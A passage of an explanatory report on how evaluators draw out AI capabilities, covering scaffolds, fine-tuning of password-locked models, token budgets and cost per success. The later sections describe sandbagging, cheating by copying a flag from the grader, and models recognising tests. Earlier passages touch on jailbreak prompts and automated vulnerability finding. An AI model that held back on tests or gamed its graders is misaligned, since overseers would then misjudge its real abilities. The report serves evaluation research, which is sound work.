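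ARC Prize keeps the Standard scaffold because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and it now reports both results. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% with that scaffold. That is still a very large improvement, but part of the reported jump came from the change of scaffold.

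### How testers raise a score

In a hypothetical test, reviewers want to know whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a program that converts image files. They first give it the code and ask whether the program is secure. The model usually replies with general advice, and only 2% of runs produce a working attack.

The testers improve the prompt by telling the model to follow every number that the program reads from a file and check whether anything limits its size. The model now looks in the right places, and its success rate rises to 8%.

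**Tools.** So far the model has had to guess what the program would do. The testers now let it run the program and give it a debugger, which shows what was in memory when the program crashed. The model can test an idea, see why the idea failed and correct it. With these tools, it succeeds in 20% of runs.

The transcripts show that in long runs the model rechecks parts of the code because its earlier notes have dropped out of the conversation. The testers make the scaffold more suitable by adding a file for notes and a step that summarises old work, and the rate rises to 30%.

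**Choosing among several answers.** The testers run the model four times and keep any attack that works. If each run has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. The gain is this large because the testers can easily check each attack by trying it on the program. A beginner given four different laboratory protocols for growing a virus might not know which was right, so having all four would help him much less.

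**Fine-tuning.** Finally, the testers train the model on a few dozen worked examples of similar flaws. A single run now succeeds 40% of the time, and four runs give an 87% chance of at least one success.

A report on this model could truthfully give any figure from 2% to 87%. These percentages are made up, but real differences can be nearly as large. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a project called AgentFlow, which compared publicly ranked scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks. The scaffolds all used the same model, but their success rates ranged from about 20% to 80%.

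The stages also differ in what they require from the developer. Anyone who can reach a model over the internet can rewrite its prompt or give it a notes file. Keeping hidden reasoning between requests requires a feature from the developer, and fine-tuning requires permission or the weights. A team with only a chat window may have to stop after the first stage.

### What earlier estimates said

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to quantify these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques applied to a model after its main training and sorted them into tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and generating data for further training.

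Davidson and colleagues converted improvements from different techniques into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the model's training compute to get the same improvement. They did this because gains on different tests, such as maths and coding, are hard to compare directly. If adding a web browser helps a model as much as training it with five times the compute, the browser's gain is 5. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains of more than 5, and some had gains of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

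For a reviewer, this means an outsider with a small budget may be able to get results that would otherwise have needed a much larger model. The estimates come from published results, not new experiments, and each applies to the benchmark it was measured on. They can't simply be multiplied together, because two techniques may fix the same weakness.

According to *Frontier Lag*, work METR published in 2024 showed that differences in elicitation affected results on certain agent tasks much more than differences between model versions. *Frontier Lag* gives no numbers for this, and the finding concerns models that are now several generations old.

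*Frontier Lag* also shows how small losses could compound. A test that falls short in nine respects, keeping 90% of the model's performance each time, would measure only 0.9^9, or 39%, of what the model could do. The paper's own example, built from published coding scores, ends at about 12%. However, several of the example's comparisons changed the model as well as the method, so part of the loss attributed to elicitation comes from using an older model. The paper also acknowledges that the factors are not really independent.

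The biggest change since 2023 is in how developers build models. Davidson and colleagues described techniques that people added to a finished system, whereas OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately, call tools and keep earlier reasoning in the conversation, and sells them with software that supports all three. A tester who uses a bare scaffold may therefore remove features that the model was trained to rely on, as happened with Sol.

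People have also started to automate the search for better scaffolds. AgentFlow describes each scaffold as a small program and uses another program to propose changes to it. Riegler and colleagues report that this process found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, using a model whose weights anyone can download. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, and two were critical. The project used 192 graphics processors for seven days. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each, they would cost about $97,000, which a well-funded criminal group could afford.

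### Experiments with abilities hidden on purpose

In an ordinary test, nobody knows how much of a model's ability the testers missed. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability in a model and checking how much of it a given method recovers.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. In the coding experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model answered like a 1-billion-parameter model unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the resulting scores with those the models achieved with it.

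The researchers first fine-tuned the locked models on examples of good answers. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to restore most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn much less from one letter than from a page of code. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on one subject sometimes unlocked a second subject locked with a different password.

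Poor examples worked much less well. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their real ability, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this result weakens what anyone can conclude from tests like Anthropic's in 2024, when the company looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude.

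The other main method was reinforcement learning, in which the testers can tell good answers from bad but don't supply good ones. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers kept the best 64 and trained the model on them, and they repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining mistakes in code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

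| Method | What the testers need | Where it worked | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers | A few expert examples, or a few hundred for multiple choice | Code, mathematics and multiple choice | Critiques of code, where scores stayed below the password level |
| Fine-tuning on weaker answers | Examples from a less able model | Raised scores above those of the weaker model | Often stayed far below the model's real ability |
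| Reinforcement learning | A way to mark answers | Code and critiques | Mathematics, when the starting answers were very poor |

Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their models resist clever prompting, and they say the models are a poor test of it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, tested prompting on password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, in which the hidden ability is harder to recover. Prompting recovered the ability in both kinds on multiple-choice questions. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models.

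A newer method tries to recover suppressed ability by switching off parts of the model. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four open models to answer 400 questions correctly, and then gave them an incentive to answer wrongly. They compared how the models' attention heads, small components that carry information between parts of a text, worked together in each case. They then switched off the small share of heads that had changed most. This recovered more of the suppressed ability than switching off randomly chosen heads on average, and it lowered accuracy when the models were told to answer correctly by at most 1.25 percentage points.

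The method needs access to the model's internal states, and its success varied from model to model. It also depends on comparison with a run in which the model was trying. Here the researchers knew which run that was because they had written the instructions, but in a real review nobody could be sure.

These experiments give good reasons to fine-tune when the developer allows it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Marks, Cundy and Bloom, 2025) similarly recommends that developers train a model on the same kind of tasks as the test to remove any deliberate underperformance, and adds that researchers still need to establish how well this works. Fine-tuning may work less well on real hidden abilities than on planted ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had just trained their models to do the hidden task well, and gave them a simple rule, to do well if the password was present. An ability that a model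 picked up by accident from a small part of its training data may take more examples to bring out. In a small experiment with models that learned the lock from the beginning instead of as a late addition, unlocking took two to four times as much data.

Nobody can write good training examples for abilities that no expert has. Reinforcement learning may still work if testers can check the result, as they can when a model breaks into a practice computer. In biology, a check may take weeks in a laboratory, and no responsible tester would carry out the most dangerous experiments.

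### What developers and governments each bring

Developers know which tools, prompts and settings their models had during training. OpenAI's staff could recognise what was wrong with Sol's scores because the missing settings were the ones OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Without that knowledge, an outside team might have spent its whole review rewriting prompts.

Developers also have far more money and computing power, and the American reviewers are poorly funded even compared with other government testers. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April 2026 one director lost the job within days of getting it, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST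 has been filling in since. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Running one model on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, with two scaffolds and six reasoning settings cost ARC Prize about $358,000 in total. That is 3.6% of CAISI's yearly allocation of $10 million. A developer may let reviewers use its model for free, which would remove most of this cost, but the reviewers would still have to pay the people who build the scaffolds and read the results.

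Government reviewers have advantages of their own, including private tests. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need tests that models have never seen. The data for DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale built with CAISI, is private for this reason.

DualChem also shows how a small government team can make up for a lack of staff by working with a company. The government and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025. Scale had the staff and experience to build a large test, with experts to write the questions and doctoral-level reviewers to check them. The government understood the dangers, could bring the right specialists together, and chose chemistry as the subject. The benchmark came out about a year and a half later, so a partnership like this has to start well before any particular model arrives. Scale, which would be selling the service, says it could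 do the same in other fields.

A private test helps reviewers avoid scores that are too high, but it doesn't help them get more out of the model, so a bad prompt still gives a misleadingly low score. Weapons specialists can help with both problems, because they can tell whether an odd-looking answer would work and can write the kind of good examples that made fine-tuning so effective in the password experiments. An agency with a private collection of software flaws could in principle train a model on them before testing it, if it was willing to put them on the developer's machines.

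The results would be best if the developer supplied its own scaffold and recommended settings, and the government supplied the tasks, the marking and a few expert examples.

### Whether outsiders always get too little

Outside testers can sometimes get as much out of a model as its developer can, although some critics of outside testing assume otherwise. In the July results for Sol, OpenAI tripled a score produced with ARC Prize's scaffold, but ARC Prize had deliberately chosen a plain scaffold to compare companies on equal terms. ARC Prize itself got 99.9% from Astra once it turned on OpenAI's features, which any developer can use.

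Outsiders can also get far more from a model than a standard test suggests. TNW reports that Nvidia built a scaffold that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. The example doesn't show that a small government team could do the same, since Nvidia has more money and engineers than most testers and TNW doesn't say how much work the scaffold took.

Developers can also miss some of what their models can do. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a comment on the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, thezvi argues that no team, however skilled, can draw out everything that internet users eventually will after release. Millions of users try things that no test plan includes, and the best methods spread quickly. Before release, the company's own staff lack this experience just as much as the government does.

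Outside testers are likely to get less out of a model than it can do when they use a generic scaffold, don't know the recommended settings, and have no time to find out why runs fail. All three problems are common in short reviews. The developer can fix the settings problem in an afternoon by sending a setup guide.

### Whether heavy elicitation exaggerates the danger

Testers may also try so hard that they measure something no real user could achieve. The best evidence for this comes from Riegler and colleagues, who built a system around a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, to look for nine flaws they had planted in a program. The system found all nine, but it included hand-written search patterns for suspicious code, a collection of ready-made attacks, and a tool that detects memory errors. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts, the model alone did not crash the program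 using any of the flaws, and it pointed to the right line of code for only two.

Reporting "nine out of nine" as the model's score would have credited the model with the work of the people who wrote the patterns. Reviewers can avoid this mistake by also running the scaffold without the model, or with a much weaker one. If the scaffold scores 50% with the weaker model and 55% with the new one, most of the danger comes from the scaffold.

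Testers can also use settings that customers can't get. After Astra's launch, OpenAI changed Sol's published score on ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. TNW reports that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. The company can learn something about the model from that score, but the score overstates what a paying criminal could have done with Sol at the time.

Scoring errors can also inflate the results. Riegler and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 4 225 automatically generated prompts intended to get past its safeguards. A second model, acting as judge, counted 40% of them as successes. One of the researchers then read the answers to those prompts and found nothing that would have helped anyone do harm. The judge had often mistaken a neatly organised refusal for cooperation. Only one person read the answers, so the finding of zero is not very secure, but three automated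 graders with stricter instructions also gave Claude much lower rates, between about 2% and 12%. The more attempts testers make, the more of these false successes they will count unless somebody reads the answers.

Strong elicitation can still be realistic. The scaffold that brought Astra to 99.9% used documented features, and ARC Prize paid less for that run than for the 62.7% one. Calling it "heavy" elicitation would be misleading, because it is closer to what an ordinary programmer gets by following OpenAI's instructions. Hand-made tools also have to be built only once. An expert may need months to write a good scaffold for finding software flaws, but if she publishes it, a beginner can use it the next day.

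Reviewers should list, next to the score, anything it depended on that an attacker might lack, such as a private training set or a specialist who steps in when the model is stuck. Without that list, officials can't tell whether the score reflects a danger from anyone or only from a well-equipped intelligence service.

### How much effort is enough for a named attacker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sensibly says that the company's own tests should come close to what the relevant attacker could get out of the model. It calls for the highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available, and also fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. It also says that OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the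 company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, repeats this almost word for word.

ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, replies that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". OpenAI does go a little further than the warning. The newer document says that it has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also says that some evaluations can help to rule a threshold out. That is reasonable for a weak attacker or a very low score, and much less so for a state with months to work on the model.

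The table applies OpenAI's rule to four attackers. It is a rough guide, and a real review would need to describe each attacker in more detail.

| Attacker | What he can use | What the test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner with an ordinary subscription | The released product and advice he finds online | Prompts from real beginners, the product's own tools, and published tricks for getting past refusals |
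| Criminal group with skilled programmers | Paid access for programmers, its own scaffold, months of time | Very few refusals, recommended settings, the best available scaffold, several tries with automatic checking |
| Anyone, if the developer publishes the weights | The model itself | All of the above, plus fine-tuning on good examples |
| State that steals the weights | The model, large computers, secret expertise | All of the above, with help from government specialists and their private examples |

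Testers can probably put in enough effort to measure what beginners could do with a model, because beginners have few resources and testers can recruit people like them and watch what they do. The hardest thing to predict is which tools other people will publish for beginners to use. A competent team can match most of what a criminal group could do in the first weeks after release, but the group can keep improving its scaffold for months after the review ends. Testers may be unable to match what a state could do, as Barnett and Thiergart warned.

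When their scores level off, reviewers should change more than one thing at a time to judge whether they have done enough for a given attacker. In Astra's results with the Standard scaffold, more reasoning had nearly stopped helping, but a change in the model's memory added more than 30 points. A team with ten days might spend the first three on the developer's recommended set-up, the next four on a second scaffold built by someone who hasn't seen the first, and the rest on studying the runs that failed in both. If the two scaffolds reach similar scores and fail for similar reasons, the result deserves more trust. If one scores 30% and the other 60%, reviewers have good reason to think a third could do better still.

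Testers could report two scores, as ARC Prize now does. One would come from beginners' prompts in the released product, and the other from the best scaffold and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If the first were 5% and the second 60%, officials would know that the danger at launch comes mainly from skilled users, and that other users could pose the same danger as soon as somebody publishes a good scaffold.

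## How much computing each attempt is allowed

Testers with a good scaffold still have to decide when to stop an attempt. A model that can't get into a network may keep trying commands indefinitely, and every command takes time and money. So testers set a limit beforehand, in tokens, dollars, hours or turns (a turn is one pass through the scaffold's loop). If the model reaches the limit without finishing, they count the attempt as a failure.

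The token limit can determine whether an attempt succeeds. On Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least six of its twelve successes into failures.

Totals this large come mostly from rereading, because testers usually count the whole conversation again on every turn. If the conversation averages 100,000 tokens over 500 turns, the model uses 50 million tokens, even if it writes only a short command each turn.

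Some models also achieve much more per token than others. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) tested models on designing the physical layout of circuits. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 on average with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

The right limit, like the right scaffold, depends on which attackers the testers are worried about. A test that allows 100 million tokens per attempt may measure what a model can do with more computing than a beginner on a cheap subscription could afford.

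### One long attempt or many short ones

Testers with 50 million tokens for a task can use them all on one attempt, or run ten attempts of 5 million tokens each and count the task as solved if any succeeds. In one long attempt, the model can build on what it has learned. Short attempts help if the model tends to settle on a wrong idea early, because each one starts fresh, but somebody has to be able to tell which of the ten answers is right.

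Long attempts run into the limit on how much text a model can read at once, called its context window. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers at UK AISI handled this limit with compaction. Whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary, which replaced the earlier turns. The attempt could then continue far beyond 200,000 tokens, the smallest context window in the study. But a summary leaves things out. If the model found a password on turn 12 and the summary doesn't mention it, the model has to find it again.

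McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. The ten short runs did better on average on all five benchmarks. The gain was 19 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions, but only 3 on SWE-Bench Pro, where models repair real software. Splitting the tokens helps only when each run gets enough tokens to make progress. On the academic questions, ten runs overtook one when the total reached about 219,000 tokens; on the software repairs, this took 23 to 30 million. Newer models gained less from the split, and on a mathematics benchmark three of them did slightly worse with ten runs than with one.

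A few medium-length sessions may work better than one long session or many short ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens a session on problems with no known best answer, such as packing shapes tightly. They rated each agent's best solution so far on the Elo scale used in chess. Repeatedly starting afresh and keeping the best result gains 400 points on this scale for every tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents beat that rate at first, but after the first few compactions none did, and most fell below it. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens finished 264 points ahead of a single long session and 355 ahead of ten short ones, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons.

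### The March 2026 study

Until late 2025, testers lost little by setting modest limits, because most models soon got stuck and extra tokens only added to the cost. In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular reported that this was no longer true of hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how the two organisations ran some of their private tasks on models released before November 2025 and on models released that month. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

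Both older and newer models did better with larger token budgets, and the newer ones gained more. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. The models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a reviewer who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

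UK AISI and Irregular caution that they tested only hacking and made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, so more data could change the curves and the points where they level off. They also couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, but the difference between older and newer models probably comes from the models, since both used the same type of scaffold. The 8% would be only about six tasks in the suite of 71 hacking tasks that UK AISI used in its later work.

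### What another doubling would buy

In the March study, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI illustrates why this matters with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes log₂(25), or about 4.6, doublings, so the gain per doubling is:

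(30 − 5) / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 percentage points

If the success rate kept rising by 5.4 points with each doubling of the token budget, the model would succeed about 35% of the time at 100 million tokens and 41% at 200 million.

The same line gives absurd answers if extended far enough. It reaches zero at about 1 million tokens, below which it predicts a negative success rate, and it doesn't reach 100% until about 400 billion tokens. At best it describes the middle of the range, and the two figures used to draw it are illustrative, not measured.

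Even the prediction for 100 million tokens could be too high or too low. If the model fails the remaining tasks because it doesn't know a certain technique, another 50 million tokens would add almost nothing. But if several tasks need about 60 million tokens, the success rate would jump once the limit passed that point. The slowdown that Liu and colleagues found is a reason to expect results below the line in very long sessions, though their problems were not hacking tasks.

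### Capability as a curve

UK AISI's later work replaces the single score with a curve of success rate against token budget. Suppose a model attempts a task five times, succeeding after 3 million, 8 million and 40 million tokens and failing twice. Its success rate is 0% with a budget of 2 million tokens, 20% with 5 million, 40% with 10 million and 60% with 50 million. Averaging over many tasks gives a smoother curve. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final success rate is only a lower bound on what the model could achieve with more tokens.

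McFadyen and colleagues drew such curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. For the five benchmarks that don't test hacking, they compared the score at the highest limit that testers usually report with the score at the higher limit used in the study.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
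| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The researchers also had to estimate the usual limits for the two software benchmarks, because other testers report those limits in hours or turns.

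AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post that summarises this and related work, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table seems to contradict this because it starts from a much higher limit. Most of the improvement comes in the first few million tokens, which some testers don't allow.

Readers often can't tell which kind of tester produced a score. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for these benchmarks, including developers' own reports, and 42 of them (69%) did not state a token limit.

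Testers usually derive curves of this kind from long runs, by counting how many had succeeded after 2 million tokens, 5 million and so on. But a model that knew it had only 2 million tokens might plan differently and hurry. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* in February 2026, raised this objection to METR's curves and thought they probably understated what a model could do with a small budget. If UK AISI's curves are also too low at the small-budget end, the gain from a larger budget is somewhat smaller than they suggest.

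### Human time, tokens and the time horizon

A task that takes a person longer generally takes a model more tokens. UK AISI compared the two for 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, using the cheapest successful run for each. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here c is a constant. Doubling the human time multiplies the tokens by 1.6 if b is 0.7 and by 2 if b is 1. UK AISI adds that a one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. These examples are best treated as loose orders of magnitude, because they increase much faster than the formula allows: an hour-long task should need at most about sixty times the tokens of a one-minute task. Token use on individual tasks also varies widely around the trend.

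A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model that UK AISI tested finished The Last Ones, a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

The limit on how many tokens a model can use per attempt affects its time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress. UK AISI defines a model's horizon as the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon for hacking from about 2 hours to 14.

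If running out of tokens were the only reason models failed long tasks, a 20-fold higher token limit should have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold under the power law. The horizon grew about sevenfold, so models must also fail long tasks for other reasons, such as mistakes they never notice.

In May 2026, the longest task in UK AISI's suite took a person 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Unless the institute has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond anything it tested and needs caution. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported the same month that the newest models solved nearly all the longest tasks even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI's researchers said then that they could no longer calculate time horizons reliably without that limit.

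The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower. An official planning six months ahead would expect horizons to grow about fivefold if they doubled every 80 days, but about twelvefold if they doubled every 50. Both trends are based on a handful of models and a test suite in which the best of them solved nearly every task, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

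### What a run and a success cost

At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. A review with 100 tasks and 10 repeats of each would cost:

100 × 10 × $10 = $10,000

That is a thousandth of CAISI's reported yearly budget. Repeating the whole test on two checkpoints with two scaffolds would bring the cost to $40,000, and a suite of only hard tasks would cost more. Even so, a government would save very little money by stopping its tests at 2 million tokens.

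Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. An invented example with 100 attempts at each limit illustrates the measure.

| Token limit | Average cost of an attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.60 | 1 | $60 |
| 10 million | $2.50 | 10 | $25 |
| 50 million | $10 | 30 | $33 |
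| 100 million | $18 | 33 | $55 |

The cost per success is high when the token limit is very low, because very short attempts almost always fail. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. UK AISI and Irregular found this dip in their own results and suggest that testers use it to choose a limit without overspending.

The dip is a better guide to an attacker's costs than to a model's abilities. In the example, it comes at 10 million tokens, where the model succeeds 10% of the time, though it can reach 33% with longer attempts. An attacker who can fail unnoticed would do best to make many attempts of 10 million tokens each, at an expected cost of $25 per success, while one who can't would be willing to pay for longer attempts. Reviewers who want to know the most a model can do have to test well past the dip.

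### Telling a plateau from a run cut short

Testers want to know whether a low score means that the model has done all it can or that they stopped too soon. McFadyen and colleagues look at how much the score rose during the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

The growth rate, g, is the number of percentage points the score gains per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve is counted as flat if g is below 1. By that rule, all ten models tested on the hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the rule is very sensitive to chance. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, there are 355 attempts, so one extra success adds 0.28 points to the score and gives g a value of 0.9. Two extra successes give 1.9, so two lucky late successes can make a flat curve count as rising.

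Failed attempts ended for different reasons on different tests. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of attempts ran out of tokens when the model got no feedback on its answers. On SWE-Bench Pro and the medical questions, the researchers stopped more than nine attempts in ten because the model kept submitting the same answer. More tokens might have turned some of the Terminal-Bench failures into successes, but they probably would have helped little when the model was repeating itself.

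A model may also stop long before its limit. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR staff, describes a benchmark that gives agents ten hours to train another model. Several agents quit after an average of two to four hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. Raising the limit to twenty hours wouldn't help those agents, but a prompt telling them to keep working might.

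The most direct check is to rerun the test with a much higher limit. *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents write training tasks for other models, raised one agent's time from 45 to 180 minutes. Its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, so the low score had mostly reflected the short time limit. In February, METR (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million because its performance hadn't clearly levelled off, but the model's time horizon barely changed.

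A late rise in a model's score can be an artefact of the token limit. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it counted unfinished runs as failures at every point on the curve. Some models' scores jumped near the end because the scaffold prompted them to submit their work before the tokens ran out.

### Where more tokens help little

HealthBench shows the clearest plateau. All six models' scores levelled off within its usual 16,000 tokens, and another 10 million added almost nothing. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack, and least when it gets no feedback. A model answering a medical question can't check its answer by examining a patient. Extra tokens might also help little with planning a biological weapon, but a test of medical conversations is not enough evidence to assume so. The plateau may also come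 from the scaffold or from the second model that graded the answers.

Feedback can also inflate a test's results. McFadyen and colleagues ran one version of their experiment in which they told the model after each answer whether it was right. Repeated answers then raised the success rate on the academic questions by 25 points, compared with 9 without feedback. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, but much less so for laboratory work.

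METR's results are the main evidence against large token budgets in software engineering. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and described the effect as "modest beyond 5M tokens". UK AISI acknowledged in March that its findings might not hold for all software tasks. Both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, like the newer models in the March study, so model age doesn't explain the difference between METR's results and UK AISI's. The kind of task or the scaffold might explain it, but no one has yet run the comparison needed to find out.

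Other studies also find limits to what extra computing can achieve. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that improve other models. On the hardest benchmark, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved mathematics problem, which could have been luck. The agents used the tokens to refine their first strategy and didn't look for a better one. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found diminishing returns and eventual plateaus among models from every period it examined. But newer models could generally benefit from more computing, so a limit that was ample for last year's models may be too low for this year's.

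METR doesn't claim to know where the limits are. joelbkr reports that on a set of machine-learning research tasks, results from single attempts level off with time, while the best result from shorter attempts keeps improving as more are made. In July, METR (2026) wrote that a score at one fixed level of spending is informative enough for most purposes if performance reliably levels off early as spending rises, and less useful if it doesn't.

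### Minimum informative budgets and cheaper forecasts

UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets at which a failure is evidence about the model. Its test is whether the model's reach, the range of tasks it can solve, has stopped growing as the budget rises. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two separate attempts, so a single lucky success does not count.

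Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 tasks with 10 million tokens, 48 with 50 million and 48 with 100 million. Reviewers could reasonably treat 50 million as an informative limit for that model, scaffold and set of tasks. If the model instead solved 55 tasks with 100 million, they would have to test with more tokens or report that they had found no ceiling. They would also need to repeat these tests for the next model, since newer models tend to make better use of long runs.

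Finding the right budget this way requires runs that exceed it, so UK AISI also wants to forecast the results of long runs from shorter ones. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports some success. A full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks, at 50 million tokens a run, could use nearly 27 billion tokens. Statistical fits to 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The forecasts are weaker on tasks that no earlier model could solve, which are often the ones a government most wants to know about.

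Reviewers will still need some full-length runs, but they can choose which tasks get more of them. UK AISI describes an adaptive method in which testers stop when an estimate is precise enough and continue where it is uncertain, rather than fixing the number of repeats in advance. If 50 of 100 tasks needed only three runs each instead of ten, the 350 runs saved would allow 17 runs of each remaining task without increasing the total. The cost would probably still rise, because hard tasks use more tokens per run than easy ones.

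## Models that recognise a test, hold back or cheat

Better scaffolds and larger token budgets raise a model's score only if the model uses them to do the task. Some models may instead do badly on purpose or get the points without doing the work, in which case the score does not reflect their capability.

Suppose testers tell a model to break into a practice network and find a hidden flag. The model might write in its reasoning that the network looks artificial, then break in as instructed. It has recognised the test, but the score is still accurate. If it has the skill to break in but deliberately tries only attacks that won't work, it is sandbagging, and the score is too low. If it copies the flag from the scoring program without entering the network, it is cheating. Counting this as a success makes the score too high, but counting it as a failure may make the score too low, because the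 model might have been able to break in honestly.

Recognising a test therefore affects a model's capability score only if the model then behaves differently. The score could fall if the model holds back, or rise if it tries harder than it would for an ordinary customer.

### How often models recognise tests

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. In a follow-up, OpenAI studied a broader habit, in which models reason about how someone will grade, reward or supervise their work. This habit became more common during OpenAI's ordinary capability training of o3 and newer models, and it appeared in capability tests and games as well as in safety tests.

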